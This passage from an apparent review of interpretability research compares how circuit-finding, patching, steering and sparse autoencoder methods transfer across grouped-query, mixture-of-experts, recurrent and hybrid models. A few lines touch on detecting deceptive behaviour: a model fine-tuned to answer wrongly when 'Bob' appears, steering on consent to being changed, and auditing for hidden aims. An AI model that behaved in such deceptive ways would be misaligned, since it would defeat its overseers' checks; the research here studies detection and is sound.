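In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging ablation was in the first layer, for both IOI and facts. Every later layer depends on what the first one adds to the residual stream, so zeroing many of its attention heads at once (half of them in the 1.5B model, a quarter in the 7B model) may break the model in general instead of removing a circuit for a particular task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that some ablations are harmless, but not that the first-layer damage is specific to names or facts. Measuring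 how well the model predicts ordinary text after the first-layer ablation would test whether it is.

He also found that the same Qwen2.5 heads dominated for both easier and harder facts. He considers this a kind of stability that would help safety monitoring, but general damage to the model would produce the same result.

There is a reason besides GQA for the first layer to matter more in Qwen2.5. As *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) explains, Pythia runs the attention and MLP layers of a block in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence:

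Pythia: h″ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

Qwen2.5: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h′ = h + Attn(h)

In Pythia, the first MLP layer doesn't take the first attention layer's output as input, so ablating heads in that attention layer doesn't affect it. In Qwen2.5, the ablation corrupts the MLP layer's input, and the error carries through to its output. The two families also differ in activation function, vocabulary, training data and training method. Venkatesh prompted them differently too, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate architecture from training, but considers GQA the simplest explanation. Because the six models come from only two families, any of these differences could be responsible.

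The induction test is less vulnerable to the first-layer problem because it scored heads by where they attend. But its result for the smallest Pythia model is suspicious. Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, and his figures imply that the model gave the correct token about 1/2,000 of the probability it would get from random guessing. Yet *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports induction scores for heads in the same model, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every standard model with more than one layer. The test's prompts probably caused the poor result.

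Venkatesh reports inconsistent results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. His table lists one ablation for factual recall, and at one point he writes that all three Qwen2.5 models needed exactly one, but elsewhere he writes that this model needed eight. Eight seems more plausible, since disabling the whole first layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 36%, and it still gave some correct answers with two layers disabled. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which the circuit collapses into a single bottleneck. If eight is correct, size made a large difference within one architecture. If one is correct, the circuit was no more concentrated in the larger models, although its bottleneck was in a different layer.

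### A comparison with mislabelled models

A second study seems to point the other way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. They also switched off single attention heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Switching off the most influential head changed 43–63% of the answers in the four models they label MHA and 20% in the two they label GQA. They infer that findings from MHA models may not transfer to the GQA models that companies now deploy.

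Two of the four models labeled MHA are Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), all the dense Qwen2.5 models use GQA, and the 1.5B model has two key-value heads, as Venkatesh says. The 1.5B model has the largest effect in the experiment, 63%. With the labels corrected, the four GQA models score 20%, 20%, 43% and 63%, and the two remaining MHA models score 43% and 47%, so there is no sign of a difference between the groups.

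The same mistake appears in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which uses Llama-3.2-1B as its example of MHA, though *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists 32 query heads and eight key-value heads for that model. Checking the number of key-value heads before comparing attention types would catch this error.

Even if the labels had been correct, the two studies would not have contradicted each other. Usama and Chang zeroed the output of one head, while Venkatesh disabled a group. Removing one head could have little effect even in a model where removing its whole group has a large effect.

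Usama and Chang's main result concerns how similar different models are inside. They gave two models the same problems and collected each model's activations in a matrix, X or Y, with one row per problem. After subtracting the mean activations, they computed a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Ignoring rotation and overall scale, the score is 1 if the models arrange the problems in the same pattern and near 0 if their patterns are unrelated. The researchers split each model at its "decision point", the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input, such as those about induction heads,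 should generalise across architectures, but findings about later reasoning circuits probably will not.

The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow. Networks with random parameters scored 0.864 against each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. Random networks have learned no induction heads, so a high score is poor evidence of shared circuits. The low score after the decision point is more interesting, but activations near the end of a model largely determine the next token, so models with different vocabularies and ways of phrasing an answer could differ there even if they reached the answer in the same way.

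### The missing comparison

DeepSeek's models go further than GQA by using multi-head latent attention, in which a layer compresses the information for all its keys and values into one short vector. Each head rebuilds its own keys and values from that vector, with a separate signal for position. Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 24 layers for *Through the Bottleneck*. All five induction heads they detected were in one layer, and they suggest that the shared vector forces such heads into the same layer. But they trained only one model and compared it with published results on MHA models. Trott found that the layer in which a head forms can vary between training runs of the same design, so one run is not enough to show that the architecture caused the grouping.

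None of these studies compares models that differ only in their attention. Such an experiment would take four steps:

1. Train models with MHA, with GQA and with latent attention on the same text in the same order. Keep the tokeniser, the block design and the number of query heads the same. GQA models have fewer parameters in their key and value matrices, so train an extra version with slightly wider MLP layers to make up the difference.
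2. Repeat this from several random starts and at several sizes, to compare the effect of attention with the effects of chance and scale.
3. Ablate single query heads in every model, then groups of equal size. Replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, which keeps the activations closer to normal.
4. After each ablation, measure the loss on ordinary text as well as on the task.

The experiment would take less compute if it started from existing models. *GQA* (2023), the Google paper that introduced the design, describes how to convert a trained MHA model by averaging the key and value matrices of several heads, then training it for a small fraction of the original steps. Researchers could convert a Pythia model this way and give an unconverted copy the same extra training. Because the converted model would start with circuits that formed under MHA, the comparison would show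 whether those circuits survive when heads share keys and values, but not which circuits a GQA model would learn from scratch.

### Patching when the experts can change

Expert layers cause a different problem. The router multiplies the vector h at a token by a matrix W to get a score for each expert, then chooses the k experts with the highest scores. In a common version, it turns those scores into weights and adds up the experts' outputs:

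s = Wh

gⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ), summing over the chosen experts

output = Σⱼ gⱼ Eⱼ(h)

A small change to a layer's input usually changes its output only slightly, but if it alters which experts have the highest scores, a different MLP runs. Suppose a researcher patches an activation, and its effect reaches the next layer as a single number h. That layer has two experts and runs the one with the higher score. The router scores expert A as h and expert B as 2 − h. Expert A adds 2h to the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", and expert B subtracts 3h. Lowering h from 1.1 to 0.9 switches the layer from expert A to expert B, so instead of adding 2.2 to the preference for "Paris", the layer subtracts 2.7.

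| h | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs | Effect on preference | Effect if A had to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (original) | 1.10 | 0.90 | A | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1.05 (small patch) | 1.05 | 0.95 | A | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.90 (larger patch) | 0.90 | 1.10 | B | −2.70 | 1.80 |

The larger patch lowers the preference by 4.90, of which 0.40 comes from giving expert A a different input and 4.50 from the switch to expert B. The patch does cause the whole drop, but a researcher who assumed that the patched activation carried the information about Paris would be mostly wrong. Barez and colleagues describe this as a difficulty in separating the patch's own effect from that of later routing. In real models several experts run at once, and the one that drops out tends to have a low weight, so the jumps are usually smaller.

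Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They replaced active experts in up to three layers and recorded how much the model's preference between two answers changed. They tried to predict this change from derivatives, which show how fast the output changes with each activation. Researchers use such estimates to choose which interventions to test. In the example above, the derivative at h = 1.10 would predict a preference of 1.80 after the larger patch, because it contains no information about expert B.

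The average error was 0.055 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma. Keeping the later layers' choice of experts fixed made the error about 220 times smaller for Qwen and 90 times smaller for Gemma, while the effects kept more than 90% of their average size. Switching experts therefore accounted for little of the average effect but nearly all of the prediction error. Sampling the derivatives at 20 points instead of five hardly reduced the error.

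Xu and colleagues also built a correction that estimates which experts will switch. With it, they found 79% of the five most influential combinations of replacements in Qwen, up from 63%. For now, the correction takes more computation than making the replacements and running the model. Direct patching still measures the total effect correctly in an MoE model, but the shortcut that researchers need to search a large model is less reliable. The search is also larger. K2-Horizon has over 11,000 experts, and in each layer a router can choose about 40 trillion sets of eight.

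Researchers can make patching results easier to interpret by running each patch twice, once letting later routing change and once holding it fixed. They also need suitable controls. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes patching one expert's contribution and comparing the effect with that of patching other experts active for the same prompt. Without this comparison, an expert might look important even though patching any other active expert would have had the same effect. *RouteVerify* (2026) warns against comparing the effect of patching the router with that of patching the residual stream. Patching the residual stream replaces much more of the computation, so a larger effect there doesn't show that routing is unimportant.

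### Are experts readable?

If each expert handles one kind of text, researchers could describe a few thousand experts instead of millions of neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that expert layers make neurons easier to interpret and that the experts have jobs researchers can describe.

They first tested neurons in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code. For each concept, they trained classifiers on between one and 64 neurons from the same layer or expert. Classifiers using one neuron often did nearly as well as those using many in MoE models, but clearly worse in dense models. The MoE advantage was greatest in models that run a small share of their experts. Total size does not seem to explain the advantage, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, did better than a dense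 7-billion-parameter model from the same developer.

But the comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai found the same problem when a simple clustering of tokens made neurons look almost as selective. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best result from any layer or expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model of the same depth has 48 MLP layers, so the MoE model has far more chances to score well by luck. Sorting a dense model's tokens into similar groups before testing its neurons would make the comparison fairer.

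For whole experts, a language model wrote each one-sentence label from the 20 texts where the expert contributed most. A second model then used the label to distinguish new texts where that expert was active from texts where other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. They describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

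In a further test on 30 experts in OLMoE, the labelled expert usually ranked among the top eight contributors to the expected word. OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this ranking mostly shows that the router had chosen the expert. On prompts meant for other experts, the labelled expert was idle 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen one would be idle 87.5%. The labels seem better at predicting when an expert will run than at explaining what it contributes.

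Ye and colleagues conclude the opposite, that single experts respond to unrelated things. They think the meaningful unit is a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts from layer to layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows one path in a clock time, another before a list and a third in Python code. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, English and Chinese words for "overseas" share a path through nine layers.

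To explain this, they split the vector at each layer into the part that affects the router's scores and the rest, then grouped tokens by each part separately. In groups based on the part the router uses, about four in ten tokens were distinct, while groups based on the other part were nearly all repetitions of one token. This suggests that routing depends more on a word's function than on its spelling. It is weaker evidence that paths are unusually readable, because at least 95% of the groups were interpretable with either part. There are also about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers with 32 experts each, so tokens that share a path probably have similar vectors, and tokens with similar vectors might form sensible groups in a dense model too.

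Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) make a related objection in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. They argue that specialisation therefore comes from how the model arranges its vectors, and that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding that arrangement. They found that the experts a model used on a prompt did not predict the ones it used while writing the answer. An auditor who checked routing only on the prompt could therefore miss experts that matter later in a long answer. They also found that unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts in some deep layers.

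These conclusions are partly compatible, because an expert can have one clear main function and still process many unrelated tokens. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts based on their strongest contributions, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick counted how often experts were used, however little they contributed. Similarly, SoLU neurons looked much clearer to people who saw only their strong activations.

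### Forcing tokens onto a path

If a path carries meaning, forcing tokens onto it should affect what the model writes. To test this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found the expert that a set of related tokens used most often at each layer, then raised that expert's router score while the model was writing. When they moved a colon in Python code onto the path for clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% on a random path.

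Topics had less effect. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still under 1% and the text hardly changed. Of nine topics, only religion and money strongly affected these probabilities. Raising the scores for only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits, possibly because each digit makes another more likely.

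The intervention also gave the chosen expert about 96% of the total weight, whereas a top-scoring expert normally gets about 42%. When the researchers forced the religion experts to run at close to their normal weight, religious words were still about three and a half times as likely as without any intervention. Random experts had no such effect, so the choice of expert does affect the output.

The result did not carry over well to other MoE models. The religion path had about half the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's design, in which some experts run for every token, prevents a topic from concentrating in any single expert, though the models differ in other ways. K2-Horizon also has an expert that is always active. A researcher who finds meaningful paths in one MoE model would therefore have to search for them again in another.

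## Models that are not transformers

Recurrent models differ more from the standard transformer than models with grouped-query attention or expert layers do, because they remove attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, they keep a state of fixed size and update it at each token. The best-studied examples are Mamba, a state-space model (SSM) introduced by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, and RWKV, both from 2023. If interpretability findings and tools still work on these models, researchers should have less reason to worry about smaller design changes.

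### A state instead of attention

A Mamba block does the work of both the attention layer and the MLP layer, and adds its output to a residual stream as they do. In the smallest model, Mamba-130M, it first widens the vector at each token from 768 numbers to 1,536 channels. A short convolution then mixes each channel's value with its values at the three previous tokens. To carry information further, each channel has a state h of 16 numbers, which the block updates at every token t:

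hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here x is the channel's input and y is its output. A determines how much of the old state remains, B how much of the input enters the state, and C how the output depends on the state. The model computes all three from the current input, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others, largely by adjusting a step size Δ. In a simplified version where the state is one number, A = exp(−Δ) and B = Δ. Suppose the old state is 5 and the input is 2. If Δ is 0.01, the new state is 4.97, so the token has almost no effect. If Δ is 3, the new state is 6.25, and nearly all of it comes from the new token.

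Each RWKV block still has two steps, one that resembles an MLP layer and one that is a form of linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax so that the model can add each token's key and value to a running total instead of storing them for every token.

The states of Mamba-130M hold about 590,000 numbers, however long the text is. Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, stores 18,432 numbers for every token and passes that total after 32 tokens. Mamba must therefore compress earlier text, which makes its circuits hard to trace. In a transformer, an induction head has a separate attention weight for each earlier token, so a researcher can see that it attends to "lamp", for example, and remove that connection. Mamba's state is a sum over all the tokens so far, and no component has a list of attention weights to inspect.

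### Steering, lenses and probes

Many interpretability methods use only the residual stream, which recurrent models also have. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these methods on recurrent models.

To test steering, the researchers compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. The models answered two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether they would consent to being changed. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added multiples of the difference to the residual stream. Steering had similarly modest effects on Mamba and BTLM, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. It affected RWKV less than Llama 2, but more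 consistently. These are the largest effects at any layer, so some may be due to chance.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They added a "use French" direction to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, and the model wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering the residual stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

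The second method, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It applies a learned linear map to the residual stream and then the model's usual scoring step. In Mamba and RWKV, as in Pythia, the estimates improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the estimate was mostly just the input token. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, not because it is recurrent.

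In the third test, on hidden knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM to answer wrongly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They trained simple classifiers on activations from easy Alice questions, then checked whether these could identify the truth on hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM over 11 tasks. Another method scored 0.76 for Mamba and averaged 0.71 for BTLM. The paper's summary makes this gap seem much larger because it gives BTLM's score on a single task, 0.52, instead of its average. On modular addition and squaring, every method scored close to guessing in both models.

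A more ambitious attempt at steering is less convincing. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, concluded that layer 20 of Mamba-130M forces information through too few channels. They multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 dimensions by five and another 155 by two. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning.

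But 590 of 768 dimensions is most of the layer, which hardly suggests a narrow bottleneck. The paper names instruction following as Mamba's biggest improvement, at 17.5%, yet its comparison of steering targets shows 72.5% accuracy on that benchmark both with and without steering. It also reports that the 130-million-parameter model scored 100% on LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, with inputs cut to 256 tokens, which is too short to test that ability. Mohan and colleagues then retrained Mamba with seven design changes at once, so its improvement doesn't show that removing the bottleneck was responsible.

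### Locating and editing facts

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B. They ran prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", copied single activations from that run into a run about Pelé, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" this restored. Across 400 facts, activations mattered at the last token of the name in early and middle layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models.

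The components responsible were different. In Pythia, the outputs of MLP layers matter at the name and not at the end of the prompt, which makes them the natural place to look for stored facts. No part of a Mamba block is as clearly specialised, so the team had to search for the right place to edit a fact. They used ROME, a method that changes one matrix just enough that the model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", for example. A good edit should also hold when the prompt is reworded and leave facts about other presidents unchanged. The team tested edits to each of the block's three large matrices on 2,000 facts. Edits to any of the three could work in a range of early and middle layers, but edits to the output matrix gave the best results. ROME carried over to Mamba, but the team could not work out which matrix to change from knowing where transformers store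 facts.

Cutting the link between two tokens proved harder. Because the state update is linear, one can calculate how much of token k remains in a channel's output at a later token q:

contribution = C_q · (A_q · … · Aₖ₊₁) · Bₖ · xₖ

This gives each channel something like an attention pattern, although Mamba-2.8B has 5,120 channels per layer, while Pythia-2.8B has 32 heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this contribution, but information about token k often remained available to the model because the convolution had already copied it into the next three tokens. A nonlinear function after the convolution makes that copy hard to remove exactly. They settled for replacing the token's input with an average in ten neighbouring layers, which cuts the token off from all later tokens at once. The results resembled those for GPT models but could not show that a fact travels directly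 from the name to the end of the prompt.

The team suspects that the shared pattern comes from the task. A model that processes text from left to right cannot recognise "Michael Jordan" before the last token of the name, so that token is the first useful place to recall facts about him. If so, future models that process text from left to right should show the pattern too, even if they replace attention with something else.

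### Two familiar circuits

Mamba can continue repeated sequences without attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found out how by patching Mamba-130M on random tokens. Changing the state in layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, enough to cut its odds more than a thousandfold. No other layer had an effect much above 2. For the sequence "pear seven lamp blue", followed by "pear seven", the mechanism is roughly this:

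1. At "blue", the convolution in layer 17 combines "seven" and "lamp", and the layer stores the pair in its state.
2. At the second "seven", the layer retrieves what came after the first one and raises the score of "lamp".

Mamba needs only one layer for this because its convolution does what a previous-token head does in a transformer, much as blended keys did in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer toy transformers. Mamba therefore follows nearly the same procedure as a transformer but carries it out with almost entirely different components.

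Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied the name-picking task in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Their prompts used three names, as in "Ana, Ben and Cara went to the park. Cara and Ana gave a ball to", where the answer is "Ben". To find the layers that move relevant information between tokens, they disrupted this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were always among those restored. Subtracting the average activation for one name in layer 39 and adding the average for another changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Automated methods for finding circuits in transformers also worked on this model, and the researchers extended one to show which token positions mattered.

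Still, much of the procedure in Mamba has not been identified. Names in the second sentence are represented differently from names in the first, so some layer before 39 must already distinguish them. Duplicate-token heads do this in GPT-2 small, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not identify what does it in Mamba. The evidence for a shared circuit is therefore weaker here than for induction.

Both studies found that Mamba stores a word one token late. For example, "lamp" enters the state at the next token, "blue", and a name also enters at the token after it. Neither study found the reason. A researcher used to transformers might patch the state only at the word itself and miss the effect.

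### How many features match

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the features of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythias trained from different random starts and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia. Replacing attention seems to change the features less than retraining the SAE does. The correlations for a small RWKV model were slightly lower.

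The baselines make this a good experiment, but it probably overstates Mamba's similarity to the transformer a little, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for the best match. The closest pairs are also mostly simple features, such as one for a single punctuation mark, which almost any language model would need. More abstract features typically correlated between 0.3 and 0.8. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity, so researchers who switch from SAEs to neurons may lose a way to compare architectures.

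A larger claim followed in September 2026. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens and report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are aligned with a Pythia feature. For each pair they calculated

J = tokens where both are active / tokens where at least one is active

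They counted a feature as aligned if its best J was above 0.35, and the highest J for any feature was 0.41. If two features are equally common, a J of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the tokens where the other is. They chose the threshold after seeing the scores and acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs.

The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Pythia's larger dictionary offers more chances of a match, and Mamba's may be small enough to force unrelated things into one feature. That would explain why one Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters, a mix the team attributes to Mamba's limited memory.

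A more basic problem is that nearly all the best scores lie between 0.35 and 0.41. If one Pythia feature were active on every token, its J with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. That one Pythia feature would then appear to match every Mamba feature active on 35–41% of tokens. Reporting how often features are active could rule this out. Until then, the correlations from 2024 are much better evidence.

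### Text that appears in no fixed order

Recurrent models still predict one token at a time, but a text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several positions at each of many steps. It therefore has no single next token. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often use such a token, for example "yes" or "no", to measure how a model responds to a harmful request. In a diffusion model, the "yes" may appear at any step, and its probability depends on words the model has filled in elsewhere. If researchers patch an activation at the third step and the answer changes at the tenth, the effect may have passed through all the words chosen in between.

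Methods that need only activations are easier to adapt. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to diffusion language models, and other researchers have begun to examine these models' attention patterns. According to Barez and colleagues, little is yet known about the mechanisms inside them. Diffusion models would be a useful test of the idea that models recall facts at the end of a name only because they process text from left to right. If that idea is right, a diffusion model need not recall facts there, because it processes the whole prompt at once.

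### Hybrids

In practice, recurrent layers matter most in hybrid models, which combine them with attention. Open-weight examples include Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that hybrids use recurrent layers to keep track of long texts efficiently and attention to retrieve exact details that would be hard to compress into a state.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this division by letting a hybrid model process a text, then deleting either the attention layers' keys and values or the recurrent state. The model could not retrieve exact details at all from the state alone. When it had only the keys and values, it could still handle nearby text but lost the language, persona and tone it was supposed to use. This fits the earlier experiment in which changing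 RWKV's state made the model write in French.

It also limits what researchers can learn about hybrids from pure Mamba models. Recurrent models retrieve some exact details on their own, so a researcher who had studied only those models would expect a hybrid's recurrent layers to do the same. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and overlook the recurrent layers. Earlier work had traced retrieval in hybrids to a few attention heads, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that recurrent layers build the query. Examining only the heads would therefore show where an answer came from but not how the model formed its query. For safety, the finding about persona may matter more, because tools designed for attention heads would miss the state that carries it.

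### What carried over

The table sorts the results for purely recurrent models by how much researchers had to change.

| Method or finding | Outcome | Largest recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through the residual stream | Unchanged | 7 billion parameters |
| Tuned lens | Unchanged | 3 billion |
| Probes for hidden knowledge; activation patching | Unchanged | 2.8 billion |
| SAEs | Unchanged; many features match | 169 million |
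| Fact editing | Same method, new search for the right matrix | 2.8 billion |
| Induction | Same procedure, carried out by different parts | 130 million |
| Cutting the link between two tokens | Needed a new tool, which is less precise | 2.8 billion |
| Steering the recurrent state | New tool | 7 billion |
| Planning ahead; tracking characters' beliefs | Untested in these studies | None |

Most of the tools that carried over unchanged depend on the residual stream, while those that needed replacing depend on attention. Whether a model is a transformer may therefore be a poor guide to how well existing tools will work on it. DeepSeek-V4 is a transformer, but a tuned lens could be harder to apply to its altered residual stream than it was to Mamba. The circuit results are much narrower than the others, covering only two tasks in models with at most 370 million parameters. A hybrid of frontier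 size would combine recurrent states with expert layers, so a researcher tracing a circuit through it would have to deal with both missing attention patterns and changing expert routes.

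## Whether the methods work on frontier models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest example of a method that moved from toy models to commercial ones. Anthropic trained them on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main products, in 2024. In 2025 it used a related kind of network to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each time, the researchers found features that people could understand. That doesn't establish how much of the model the features explained, which the researchers measured differently each time.

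### What the sparsity penalty removes

An SAE rebuilds activations h as ĥ from a longer list of features f. The version Anthropic used in 2023 learns by minimising

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with constant weight λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy h by using many features at once, and we would have no reason to expect any one feature to be meaningful.

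The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Suppose only one feature is present, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. If the SAE estimates its strength as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 comes out as 0. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the few dozen most active features, but that removes weak ones too. Weak activations were also the reason to doubt SoLU's clear neurons, so researchers who switch from neurons to SAE features still have that problem.

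### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens where the feature is barely active and 98% of those where it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers found a nearly identical feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

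To measure how much of the MLP layer the features captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer normally provides, and about 95% when the SAE had 131,072 features and a weaker penalty. The team pointed out that one-layer models are a favourable case. A feature's effect on their output is almost linear, so linear features are more likely to describe them well, and the result is less likely to hold for deeper models.

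*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were much more abstract than one for Arabic script. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge.

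The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This isn't comparable to the 79% for the one-layer model, which is based on loss, because variance counts every part of a vector equally, while loss counts only what affects the model's predictions. The unexplained variance could be mostly noise, or it could include what an auditor is looking for. The dictionary also lacked features for some things the model knew. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even though most of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. If features for well-known places are this incomplete, failing to find a feature for a hidden aim is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

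### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An SAE shows what a model represents at one layer but not how the model computed it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder, such as those Hanna and Ameisen used, covers a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones, so a concept that matters in ten layers needs one feature instead of ten.

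The researchers replaced the MLP layers with these features and kept the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and draw the result as an attribution graph. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku output Sacramento. *J-Space* (2026), a community article, also lists planning in poetry and multilingual circuits among the findings.

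The researchers estimate that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs showed only a small part of the mechanism. This is partly because the method keeps the attention weights fixed. That makes the calculation linear, but it leaves out why a head attends where it does, which is the main thing researchers learned from induction heads. Researchers studying Chinchilla also found it easier to locate the relevant components than to explain them.

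Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. For a model with L layers, they need L(L+1)/2 output matrices, because each layer's features write to that layer and every later one. Separate transcoders for each layer need only L. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder has about 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as the model itself, while twelve separate transcoders have 0.45 billion. The cross-layer version has (L+3)/4 times as many parameters as the separate ones, or 16 times as many for a 61-layer model such as K2-Horizon. If neurons are readable on their own, as Cammarata argues, researchers may be able to avoid much of this compute.

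### Simple probes and random weights

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

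This result helped motivate the change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Comparing SAEs with probes is a fair test of SAEs as detectors, since a developer who wants to catch harmful requests will use whatever works best. But a probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know in advance what to look for. SAEs are more likely to be useful when nobody knows that in advance.

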